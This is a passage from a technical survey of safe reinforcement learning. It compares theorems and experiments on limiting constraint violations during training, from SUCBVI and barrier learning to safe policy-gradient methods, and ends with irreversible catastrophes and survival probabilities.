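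The margin adds HΔ_k/ξ to the corresponding bound on lost reward. Summing this over K episodes gives regret of order K^(5/6). With a constant of 1, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. Zuo and colleagues derived the three exponents by balancing violation against regret, and argue that changing the schedules alone cannot reduce regret to order √K.

FlexDOME requires a strictly safe policy to exist but does not need one as input. It does need a value for the slack, which determines both the cap on the multiplier and the margin. The threshold can be unknown if the learner receives noisy measurements of it, because the error of their average shrinks like 1/√k, much faster than the margin does.

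The size of the constant C makes the theorem hard to use. For the delivery robot with δ = 0.01, C is about 161, so the margin after a million episodes is 34, although the limit is 0.1. The margin falls to half the robot's slack only after about 5 × 10²³ episodes, and the proof allows for a violation in every episode before then. A margin this large would push the multiplier to its cap of 40, and once the robot had learned to tell its two actions apart, it would drive slowly on almost every trip.

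In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the one in the proof. On random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, averaged over five runs, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while an undamped method and the earlier damped method of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues oscillated. FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the earlier damped method when the threshold was fixed, and it oscillated when its damping was removed. The experiments are good evidence for combining a margin with damping, but the theorem does not cover a margin this small.

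In a second theorem, Zuo and colleagues state that, with settings tuned to a target ε, the current policy has zero violation and a reward within order ε of the optimum after about ε⁻⁴ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The damping takes that long to erase the effect of the starting point. But ε⁻⁴ episodes seem too few for the estimation error, which needs about ε⁻⁶ according to their bound on the potential.

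### From a vanishing excess to a vanishing probability

As the 1/k example showed, the excess can shrink to zero while the policy-level violation probability stays at 1, unless small excesses are tolerated. This is the expected outcome for damped methods because they approach the limit from above.

An operator can again turn a bound on the excess into a guarantee of strict safety by lowering the training threshold by ε. For the robot, ε = 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.03 per episode. Under the theorem of Tran and colleagues, lowering the threshold this way makes the last policy safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the operator knows the constants that the asymptotic notation omits. With δ = 1/K, the last policy's violation probability tends to zero as training runs get longer, but policies from earlier in the run have no such guarantee.

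OptPess-PrimalDual and Safe PSRL do not even guarantee that the excess over the limit shrinks to zero. In the long run, about half of their policies for the delivery robot exceed the limit by 0.1, and further training does not change this.

FlexDOME's theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violations occur after a certain episode. The violation probability after that episode is therefore at most δ, which the operator fixes before training. For a run of known length K, δ can again be 1/K. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million widens the robot's margin after a million episodes by only about 10%.

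To make the probability tend to zero within a single endless run, δ would have to shrink as training continues, for example in proportion to 1/k². This was simple for OptPess-LP because each policy's safety depended only on that episode's confidence intervals. FlexDOME's potential also carries errors from earlier episodes, but their weight shrinks like 1/k. A finite number of failed intervals would therefore raise the later excess by an amount of order 1/√k, which the slower-shrinking margin eventually covers. Zuo and colleagues do not prove this version, but with such a schedule violations should still stop with probability one, so the violation probability would tend to zero.

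## Limits on single steps and on unsafe states

A limit on an episode's expected total cost lets a harmless step offset a dangerous one. Suppose the delivery robot's trip has ten steps and its total cost may not exceed 5. If nine steps cost 0.4 each and one costs 1, the total is 4.6, which is within the limit. A limit of 0.5 on every step would rule out this trip. For some per-step limits, theorems can bound the number of unsafe events as well as the number of unsafe policies.

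### States that lead to unsafe states

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state s a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and call the state unsafe if c(s) exceeds the limit d. The learner gets a noisy measurement of c(s) whenever it enters s. Its step-wise violation is

Σ [c(s) − d]_+,

summed over every state it actually enters during training. A policy is permitted only if it has no chance at all of reaching an unsafe state.

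Staying safe can require avoiding states that are not themselves unsafe. Suppose the robot can take a street or an alley, and the alley slopes towards an icy ramp. Only the ramp is unsafe, but the robot may slide onto it whatever it does in the alley, so it has to avoid the alley too. In general, a state is potentially unsafe if every action there has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state at the next step. Working backwards from the last step finds all such states. An action is safe if it has no chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state.

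The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI, repeats this calculation before each episode using what it has observed:

1. It lowers each state's average observed cost by an allowance √(2 ln(SK/δ)/n), where n is the number of visits, S the number of states and K the number of episodes. It marks the state as unsafe only if the lowered cost is still above d.
2. For each state, action and step, it keeps a list of the next states it has seen. The lists start empty, so at first every action looks safe.
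3. It works backwards from the marked states, using these lists, to find the actions that still look safe.
4. It picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those actions. In a state with no such action, it ignores cost.
5. It runs the policy for one episode and adds any new next states to the lists.

SUCBVI is thus optimistic about safety, whereas OptPess-LP is pessimistic. SUCBVI keeps entering the alley until it has seen each action there end on the ramp. Some violations are unavoidable because the learner starts without a known safe action. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) requires zero violations throughout learning, but according to Xiong and colleagues, the learner must then already know, in part, which actions connect which states.

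### Why the total grows like √(ST)

With probability at least 1 − δ, SUCBVI's step-wise violation is of order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

up to logarithms, where A is the number of actions, H the episode length and T = HK the total number of steps. Regret also grows like √T.

The second term covers actions that lead to a state not yet listed. When this happens, the rest of the episode may go badly and add at most H to the total. It can happen at most S²AH times, because each new state adds an entry to a list and the lists can hold only S²AH entries in total.

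In an episode without surprises, the learner enters only unmarked states. After n visits, an unmarked state can exceed the limit by at most twice the allowance, and the allowance is of order 1/√n. Over N visits to one state, these excesses add up to at most order √N. The sum over all S states is largest when the T steps are divided equally among them, which gives a bound of order S√(T/S) = √(ST).

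For ten states, ten actions, a million episodes of ten steps each and δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give about 260,000 for the first term and 100,000 for the second. Total violation in such a run cannot exceed 10 million, so the bound is informative, unlike many in earlier sections.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that √(ST) is the best possible rate for any learner that gives up at most a sixteenth of the available reward. In their construction, the learner chooses one of several places and spends the last two thirds of the episode there. One place is safe and earns nothing, and the others earn 1 per step. In one version of the problem, all the profitable places slightly exceed the limit. In each of the other versions, exactly one of them is within it. With five places, ten steps and a million episodes, the excess is about 0.0004, which is too small to detect reliably in the noise.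 A learner that avoids the profitable places has no violations in the first version but earns nothing in the others.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on regret. Xiong and colleagues construct problems in which one action leads to an unsafe state that earns more reward than any other. Without the constraint, the best action is easy to find. A learner that mostly avoids the unsafe state has to choose among nearly equal options, and in one of these problems its regret is at least of order √(HST).

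### When every unsafe state is clearly unsafe

The hard problems in the lower bound have excesses that shrink as the run gets longer. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap g, the learner marks it after at most about

8 ln(SK/δ)/g²

visits. Each visit adds the state's excess to the total, so the violation from all unsafe states together is at most of order S/g, up to the logarithm, plus the S²AH² for surprises. In the example with ten states, a state with an excess of 0.1 takes up to 16,600 visits. With an excess of 0.01, it takes up to 1.7 million. These figures allow for measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. If every measurement were between 0 and 1, a quarter as many visits would be enough.

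A finite model always has such a gap, because one of its finitely many unsafe states has the smallest excess. For a given problem, violations therefore eventually grow much more slowly than √T, although the operator doesn't know how large the gap is.

Xiong and colleagues call the gap-dependent bound independent of T, but it still contains ln K because their confidence intervals cover every episode of a run of known length. With intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, like those of Dann and colleagues, the bound on visits to unsafe states would not depend on K, so with probability at least 1 − δ the visits would eventually stop. Xiong and colleagues do not prove this version.

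"Eventually" can be a long time. If the robot reaches an unsafe state only once in 10,000 episodes, 16,600 visits take 166 million episodes.

In their experiments, SUCBVI's reward converged to the highest reward a policy can earn without risking an unsafe state. Three algorithms for expected-cost limits, including one by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, converged instead to policies with a low expected violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) extends the model to costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state. It still permits violations during exploration and assumes only that some safe policy exists from the initial state.

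### A damage budget that must hold with certainty

SUCBVI uses most of its visits to measure how much damage a state causes. The task is simpler if each step causes either one unit of damage or none. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires that, with probability one, an episode contain at most b units of damage.

They illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions. Going left earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same every time. If it goes left with any positive probability p, it goes left at least six times with probability p⁶. The only such policy that satisfies the constraint always goes right, and it earns nothing.

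When expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy that depends only on the state goes left with probability 5/6. It earns 5 on average, the same as the policy with a budget, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of its episodes.

The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state, as Lu and Yi do. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget can achieve as much reward as one that uses the entire history. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes several other methods that keep a running total in this way, including Sauté RL, which also reshapes the reward.

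The learner then needs to know how much budget each action requires. The smallest budget k(s, a) that makes action a safe in state s satisfies

k(s, a) = max over s′ of [D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)],

where s′ ranges over the possible next states, and D is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 otherwise. In the example, going right requires a budget of 0 and going left requires 1. The learner starts with zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. Starting at zero matters because the formula has other solutions, such as the correct budgets plus one.

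The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, then

(1/μ) · ln(2S²A/δ)

samples of each state and action reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten states, ten actions and μ = δ = 0.01, this is about 1,220 samples per pair. Estimating all the transition probabilities to within 0.01, with the same overall confidence, would take about 61,000 samples per pair by Hoeffding's inequality.

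Requiring certainty means that rare events count as much as common ones. If every way of driving has a one-in-a-billion chance of damage at each step, every policy needs a budget of at least 10 for a ten-step trip.

### How much damage learning causes

The learner samples every state-action pair 1,220 times, including pairs that cause damage. A pair that causes one unit of damage each time would cause 1,220 units in total, and 100 such pairs would cause 122,000. This is acceptable in a simulator. The theorem assumes one anyway, because the learner must be able to try any action in any state.

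If the budget is zero, the learner can stop much sooner, because a single collision proves that an action is unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses a rule that discards an action as soon as it causes damage. An action with damage probability μ_a is then tried 1/μ_a times on average. The delivery robot would make about five fast trips, collide on the last one, and never drive fast again. The rule never discards an action that cannot cause damage.

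When states can change, the learner also discards any action that leads to a state where it has already discarded every action. This can be written as a "barrier" function that is 0 for state-action pairs that still look safe and −∞ for the rest. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) had connected the barrier to probabilities in *Assured RL*, where a policy's barrier is 0 exactly when its chance of ever causing damage is zero.

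The expected number of samples before the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1),

where ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can cause damage. With ten states, ten actions, ρ = 0.01 and a delay of five steps, this is about 277,000. The bound also limits exposure, which counts every use of an unsafe pair whether or not damage follows. Actual damage is far lower. Since the learner never samples a pair again after it has caused damage, it suffers at most one unit per pair, or 100 in total.

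In a simulated navigation task, Castellano and colleagues first had a robot learn the barrier from two million episodes of random driving. A second learner that used this barrier reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage they examined, while ordinary learning reached it in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison does not count collisions during the first two million episodes.

Discarding an action after one accident is too strict if the designer accepts some risk. For a limit of 0.1 on an action's damage probability, the same paper uses a sequential test that compares the likelihood of the observed results under a rate of 0.1 and a lower rate, for example 0.05. It discards the action once the results are 100 times as likely under the higher rate. An action with a true rate of 0.05 or less then has at most a 1% chance of being discarded. The delivery robot would need about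 50 fast trips, with about ten collisions, to discard a fast mode with a collision rate of 0.2. For rates between 0.05 and 0.1, the test guarantees neither that the action is kept nor that it is discarded.

### A constant risk per step

Other methods choose a level of risk in advance and hold it there. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, combine a learned policy with a planner that corrects it. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Here the policy proposes a normal distribution over actions, and the planner looks for the closest normal distribution that meets two requirements:

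- At each planned step, the probability of being outside the safe set is below ε.
- At the end of the plan, the probability of being outside a smaller terminal set is below ε. From any state in that set, some sequence of controls keeps the system there indefinitely.

When the distribution is normal and the safe set has flat sides, these requirements become minimum distances from each side. With three sides and ε = 0.01, the predicted average state must stay about 2.7 standard deviations inside each one.

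Pfrommer and colleagues state that the expected number of unsafe states over T training steps is at most εT. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 10,000 unsafe states in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first two million. The proof treats a violation at any point in the plan as one event of probability ε, but the planner limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, so the true rate could be higher than ε.

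The method assumes that the learner knows the dynamics exactly and that they are linear, with no random disturbance. All the risk therefore comes from the learner's own random exploration, and the designer can lower the risk at any time. With ε = 1/t² at step t, the required distance after a million steps would be about 7.2 standard deviations instead of 2.7. If the εT bound extended to this schedule, the expected number of unsafe states would be finite, but Pfrommer and colleagues analyse only a fixed ε.

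Their simulated drone had no violations in a million training steps with ε = 0.01. They achieved this by shrinking the safe sets slightly, which gave the planner room to recover from a bad action. The simulation used the same linear equations as the planner, so the result does not show how well the method works with an inaccurate model. They also penalized corrections, which trained the policy to propose acceptable actions itself. The policy then completed full-length episodes without the planner.

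### Long-term safety from yes/no feedback

When a person supervises a robot, the only feedback may be whether an action was safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use this feedback to keep every remaining action in an episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Checking one action at a time is not enough, because the agent can reach a state where no safe action is left. Their example is a racing driver one metre from a wall at 100 km/h.

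Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, does not need to know the transition probabilities, but its guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The probability that an action is safe is an increasing function of a score, which is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.
- That function is smooth and never becomes flat over the relevant range.
- Similar states and actions have similar features.
- The learner knows a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that limits how far the state can move in one step. Other policies can move it further only in proportion to how much their actions differ.

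LoBiSaRL computes a pessimistic score for an action and subtracts the most the score could fall by the end of the episode if the robot switched to the conservative policy straight afterwards. It takes the action only if the result is still high enough. For a 95% chance of a safe 50-step episode, each step must have about a 99.9% chance of being safe, since 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.95. (The theorem's printed formula for δ uses the probability that a step is unsafe instead of the probability that it is safe, apparently by mistake.) The guarantee also depends on the estimated weights being accurate enough, and there is a separate probability that they are not.

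In 100 random grid worlds, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions, while a version that checked only the current action took 3.3 on average. LoBiSaRL earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, and the simpler version earned 86%. The worlds followed the assumed scoring model, so the experiment does not test that assumption.

### Unsafe events late in training

The table compares what the four approaches allow in a very long run, if their assumptions hold.

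| Approach | Unsafe event | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| SUCBVI | entering a state with a cost above d | share of episodes tends to zero, except with probability δ |
| Barrier learning, zero budget | using an action that may lead to unavoidable damage | stops with probability one |
| Predictive control | leaving the safe set | up to about ε per step |
| Yes/no feedback | any unsafe action in an episode | up to about δ per episode |

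Barrier learning has the strongest guarantee. The expected number of unsafe actions is finite, so the probability of an unsafe action at each step tends to zero, even if the designer never lowers a confidence level during training.

For SUCBVI, suppose one of ten states is unsafe, with an excess of 0.1. Counting surprises as well, at most about 27,000 episodes (2.7%) in a run of a million can include a visit to that state. In a run of a billion, the bound is about 32,000 (0.003%). Like the other totals, this bound does not restrict when the visits happen. Harm may also continue in states that count as safe. If c(s) is the probability of a collision and d is 0.01, a robot that enters only permitted states could still collide in nearly 10% of ten-step trips. Setting d to zero would prevent this, but only if the robot can complete its trip through states with no risk.

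With predictive control or yes/no feedback, more training can improve the reward without making accidents any rarer.

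## Continuous control and neural policies: theorems and measurements

Most of the theorems so far rely on counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state. A robot whose state consists of positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state, so these counts rarely exceed one. Its policy is usually a formula or a neural network with many adjustable parameters, and changing one of them can change the robot's behaviour in every state. Methods for such robots either check safety at each policy update or learn a model that predicts what happens in states the robot has not yet visited.

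### One safe update at a time

A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes with the current parameters θ, estimates how reward would respond to a small change in each parameter, and takes a step in the most promising direction. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict this step so that an operator can stop training after any update and still have a safe policy. Write g(θ) = V_c(θ) − d for the excess cost, which is negative when the policy has slack. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, takes the step closest to the ordinary one among those that satisfy

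αh·g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + ‖Δ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where Δ is the change in the parameters, ∇g the gradient of the excess cost, h the step size and α a constant with αh < 1.

The last term makes the step safe. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the true excess after the step is at most g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + L‖Δ‖²/2. For h below 1/L, the constraint therefore keeps the new excess at or below (1 − αh)g(θ), which is still negative or zero.

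The learner has only estimates of g and its gradient, so it needs a cushion against errors in both. The cushion is

M = [(1 − αh)|ĝ| + ½(1/h − L)‖Δ‖²] / (1 + ‖Δ‖),

where ĝ is the estimated excess. If the batch is large enough for each error to stay below M with probability at least 1 − δ, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The required number of episodes grows like ln(1/δ)/M².

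Suppose the delivery robot has a single parameter θ and drives fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Take h = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and assume its estimates happen to be exact. When it drives fast on 25% of trips, the cushion is 0.028, and one update takes about 11,000 trips and raises the share of fast trips to 27%. At 48%, the cushion is only 0.0024, so the next update takes about 1.5 million trips and raises the share to 48.8%. The cautious rule from the earlier section on known safe policies needs far fewer trips because it pools all past data.

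The reward guarantee is also weaker than for finite models. Neural policies make the problem non-convex, so RL-SGF approaches a KKT point, where no small permitted change improves the reward. A much better policy may exist elsewhere.

### How the failures add up

With one constraint, the probability that at least one of K updates produces an unsafe policy is at most 2Kδ. For δ = 0.01, this bound reaches 100% after 50 updates and is uninformative from then on.

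The 1/k² confidence schedule described earlier also works here. With δ_i = 0.0152/i² in update i, the total stays at 5% however long training lasts. For the same cushion, the batch in update one million is only about six times as large as with δ fixed at 0.01.

However, if the best policy lies on the limit, as it does for the delivery robot, the cushion M tends to zero as the learner approaches that policy, and the batch size grows like 1/M². Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés suggest adding episodes until the batch is large enough for the current cushion. A learner that repeatedly checks whether the batch is large enough must also divide δ among the checks, because the bound assumes a fixed batch size.

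RL-SGF was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting five obstacles. The policy had 800 parameters, and each of 1,500 updates used 100 episodes. Over five runs, 99.96% of the 7,500 policies had an estimated cost within the limit, and about three exceeded it. With a primal-dual method, the share within the limit was 27% when the multiplier started at zero and 85% when it started at 4. With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that also restricts each update, it was 99.88%.

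The theorem does not explain this result. With δ = 0.01, a batch of 100 episodes would be enough to estimate the cost only if the cushion were about 10, but the slack in this task is at most about 0.3. Even with ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of policies appeared unsafe, which suggests the bound is very conservative here.

The safety limit was also lenient, so a policy that counted as safe in these experiments could still have collided often. With the costs used, meeting the limit guarantees only that a trajectory is collision-free with probability above 1 − 0.01 × 50, or one half. In a second task, with a robot that had to steer, the corresponding formula gives a negative number, so meeting the limit guarantees nothing.

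### A barrier inside the limit

The learner can stop the cushion from vanishing by staying a fixed distance inside the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, maximise

V_r(θ) + η ln(d − V_c(θ)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, so the best policy for this objective always has some slack. For the delivery robot, that slack is η/3. With η = 0.03, the robot drives fast 45% of the time and earns 0.67, compared with 0.7 for the best permitted policy.

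The learner starts from a policy with a known amount of slack and takes shorter steps near the limit. With m constraints, every policy across T updates is safe with probability at least 1 − mTδ. Because the slack never falls below a fixed multiple of η, the learner can choose the batch size in advance. It needs about η⁻² updates, with batches of order η⁻⁴.

The method needs about ε⁻⁶ episodes to come within ε of the best reward. That is a million episodes when ε = 0.1 and all other factors are set to 1. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a method that needs ε⁻⁴ episodes, or 10,000, but controls only the average violation. Safety throughout training therefore raises the proven bound on the number of episodes by a factor of 100 at this ε.

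The proof assumes that, near the limit, some small change in the parameters always lowers the costs at or above a minimum rate. Without this assumption, the slack could shrink to the order of e^(−1/η), about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for η = 0.03, which is too small to measure with any realistic batch.

Under further assumptions, Ni and Kamgarpour can compare their final policy with the best policy of any kind. Their policy class must be rich enough to approximate that best policy, and every change in the parameters must noticeably affect behaviour. Policies that add Gaussian noise to their actions can meet the second requirement, but neural networks that choose from a list of actions fail it as their choices become nearly deterministic. In a gridworld test, the algorithm stayed safe and converged to the optimal policy, but it needed more samples near the constraint limit.

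### Old data and biased estimates

RL-SGF discards its data after each update. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends it to use episodes from earlier policies. The new method, RSGF-RL, weights each old episode by a product of ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is the probability of the chosen action under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier one. If each ratio is at most 1.01, the weight of a 51-step episode is at most 1.66. But if the policies differ greatly and some actions have a probability of only 0.1, the general bound for ten steps is ten billion, which makes the old data useless for the guarantee.

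In simulated navigation, reusing the previous policy's episodes helped only when the researchers clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping makes the estimates less noisy but biases them. The safety theorem assumes unbiased estimates, so it does not cover the clipped version, which learned fastest.

The 2026 robot paper by Mestres and colleagues extends the theory to biased estimates. This matters because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural policies, also uses biased estimates. With high probability, a learner that starts from a safe policy then keeps its excess cost below

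b + ε + (√D·b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)),

where b is the bias in the cost estimate, b′ the bias in each component of the gradient, ε the sampling error, D the number of parameters, and β a constant that limits the step. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess decays towards this level.

More data reduces ε but not the bias. For a network with a million parameters and a gradient bias of 0.001 per parameter, the last term is at least 0.5 when α(β − Lh) = 1. The learner can still be strictly safe if it tightens the threshold by the whole bound, but this requires knowing how large the biases are.

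The batch size also grows with the number of parameters. With gradient components between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and a total failure probability of 5% over 10,000 updates, the theorem requires about 5.5 billion episodes per update for a million parameters. For 800 parameters, it still requires 3.2 million.

Mestres and colleagues nevertheless used the method with PPO-style estimates to train policies for two real robots, one controlling the whole body of a Unitree G1 humanoid and the other flying a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions. Both policies transferred from simulation to hardware without further training. The researchers state that their implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The tests are evidence that the method can produce usable policies, but they do not show that a physical robot would stay safe while it learns, because the learning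 took place in simulation.

### Policies that are safe in every plausible model

A learner can use its data more efficiently if it learns how the environment responds to actions. A Gaussian process does this by predicting the next state, with a standard deviation, for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near past observations and larger elsewhere, so it replaces visit counts as the measure of uncertainty.

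*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls a model plausible if it stays within a set number of standard deviations of these predictions everywhere. A policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. ActSafe accepts policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and also policies similar enough to an accepted one whose pessimistic cost is below the limit by a margin. As data rule out more models, the set of accepted policies grows.

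Maximising reward within the set of accepted policies may not enlarge it, for the same reason that the cautious learners in an earlier section could get stuck. ActSafe first runs the accepted policies whose outcomes are most uncertain, and only later maximises reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit. The bound on the length of the first phase contains the factor T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode. This factor is 100 million for T = 10 and ε = 0.1.

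Finding the worst plausible model is generally intractable when states are continuous. The sampling-based method of Vignola and colleagues replaces it with a finite list of random models and a safety margin. The theorem needs at least one model on the list to be close to the truth, which takes about

ln(1/δ) · exp(D_s(B²/2 + φ))

samples. Here D_s is the number of state dimensions, B limits how far the true dynamics differ from the initial model, and e^(−φ) is the chance that a random deviation in one dimension stays small. For D_s = 4, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about two billion models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

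Neither method makes the violation probability tend to zero, because δ is fixed. Lowering δ over time would not be enough. ActSafe never readmits a model it has ruled out, so if it wrongly rules out the true model, later policies can remain unsafe. Vignola and colleagues draw their models only at the start, so an unlucky draw can have the same effect. A method whose violation probability tends to zero would need to reconsider excluded models and draw new ones as training continues.

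With Gaussian processes, both methods avoided violations on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Variants that ignored model uncertainty and relied on the average prediction violated the limits.

For larger problems, both groups replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. In tests with camera images, As and colleagues first let ActSafe collect 200,000 steps of data without requiring safety. Afterwards, it still violated the limits, but much less than earlier methods did.

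Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car. The car made 60 decisions per second and had to drive around a stack of tyres, and its cost was the energy lost in collisions. After preparation on recorded driving data, its average cost over three runs stayed within the limit while its reward improved. This is more direct evidence about safe learning than the humanoid and drone tests, because the car continued to learn on the track. However, the theorem does not cover neural ensembles, whose members may all agree on a wrong prediction.

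### A critic that overestimates danger

An earlier method, from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), needs no model of the environment or safe starting policy, only a signal that reports catastrophic failure and ends the episode. A neural network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so the critic rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous.

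Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − v),

where γ is the discount factor, χ the permitted failure probability and v the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and v = 0.02, this threshold is 0.0003. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

With high probability, the failure probability of the next policy is at most

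χ + ζ − Δ_c/(1 − γ) + √(2κ)·γe/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ_c is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, κ is the permitted change in the policy, and e is the largest average effect on failure risk of following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.0001 and e = 0.01, the last term is 1.4, which is too large for a useful bound on a probability unless the critic's overestimate offsets it. An overestimate of 0.014 would offset it, but a neural critic is not guaranteed to overestimate by that much where it is needed.

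Lowering χ over time, for example in proportion to 1/√t in episode t, would not by itself make the bound on failure probability shrink at that rate, because the bound's other terms would stay the same. The designer would also have to use larger batches and smaller policy changes, and ensure that the critic keeps overestimating risk. If the actual failure probability were at most 1/√t, the expected number of failures after T episodes would be at most 2√T, or 2,000 in the first million. That total is sublinear, although failures could continue forever.

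In five simulated tasks involving navigation, manipulation and walking, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than with earlier methods. The agent still had to fail sometimes, because the critic learns from failures which states are dangerous.

### Measuring a vanishing probability

A plot of average cost over a few runs cannot show that a violation probability is tending to zero. Suppose a fixed policy completes n independent episodes without a violation. If its violation probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about

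3/n.

After 1,000 clean episodes, meaning episodes without a violation, the upper limit on the violation probability p is 0.3%. Confirming a 1/k² schedule at episode 1,000 would require showing that p is below one in a million, which takes three million clean episodes.

Training episodes do not all count towards this n, because the policy keeps changing. If 1,000 successive policies each complete one episode without a violation, the 95% limit of 0.3% applies to their average violation probability. The last policy could still have a 50% chance of violating the constraint in its next episode.

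To measure the trend, an operator can save copies of the policy after, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 episodes and test each copy with learning turned off. If p_k is expected to fall like 1/k, the number of test episodes must grow in proportion to k. Tests in a simulator cost less, but their results apply to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces the robot's rare failures.

This procedure measures unsafe events under particular policies. To estimate how often training itself produces an unsafe policy, the operator needs independent training runs, and each run counts once, however many episodes it contains. If three runs are all safe, the 95% upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run is 63%; it falls to 45% with five safe runs and 26% with ten. Testing a claimed bound of 5% takes 59 runs without a violation.

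Choosing a policy because it passed the test also weakens the result. If the operator tests 100 policies and keeps one with no violations in n episodes, a union bound raises the limit from 3/n to about 7.6/n. Scenario optimisation extends this reasoning to policies with adjustable parameters. The designer draws random scenarios and looks for a policy that is safe in all of them. For convex problems, the number of scenarios needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%, the designer needs about 300 scenarios for one parameter and about 85,000 for 800 parameters.

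Neural policies generally do not meet the convexity condition. These guarantees also require future scenarios to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues instead requires one sampled model to be close to a single true environment.

The table compares the main experiments with the theorems behind them.

| Experiment | Training runs | In line with the theorem | Outside the theorem |
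|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SGF, navigation with a safe start | 5 | bounded costs, suitable policy class | batches far too small |
| RSGF-RL with clipped weights | 5 | bounded costs | biased estimates |
| Sampling-based method, Gaussian process | 5 | type of model, safety check on every sample | far fewer samples than the worst-case bound |
| ActSafe with camera images | 10 | pessimism about cost | neural ensemble, initial phase without a safety requirement |
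| Race car | 3 | prior data, safety check across models | neural ensemble |

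## Irreversible harm and learning with a supervisor

If a violation means a scratched bumper, a violation probability that tends to zero means that damage becomes rare. If it means that the delivery robot falls into a river, there are no later episodes in which to do better. What matters then is the chance that the robot never fails. Let p_k be the probability of a catastrophe in episode k, given that there has been none before. The chance of surviving K episodes is

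(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_K).

This is the chain rule of probability, so the episodes need not be independent.

| p_k | Survival through K episodes | After 1,000 episodes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1) | 1/(K+1) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(k+1)² | (K+2)/(2(K+1)) | 50.05% | 50% |
| 0.01/(k+1)² | no simple formula | 99.4% | 99.4% |

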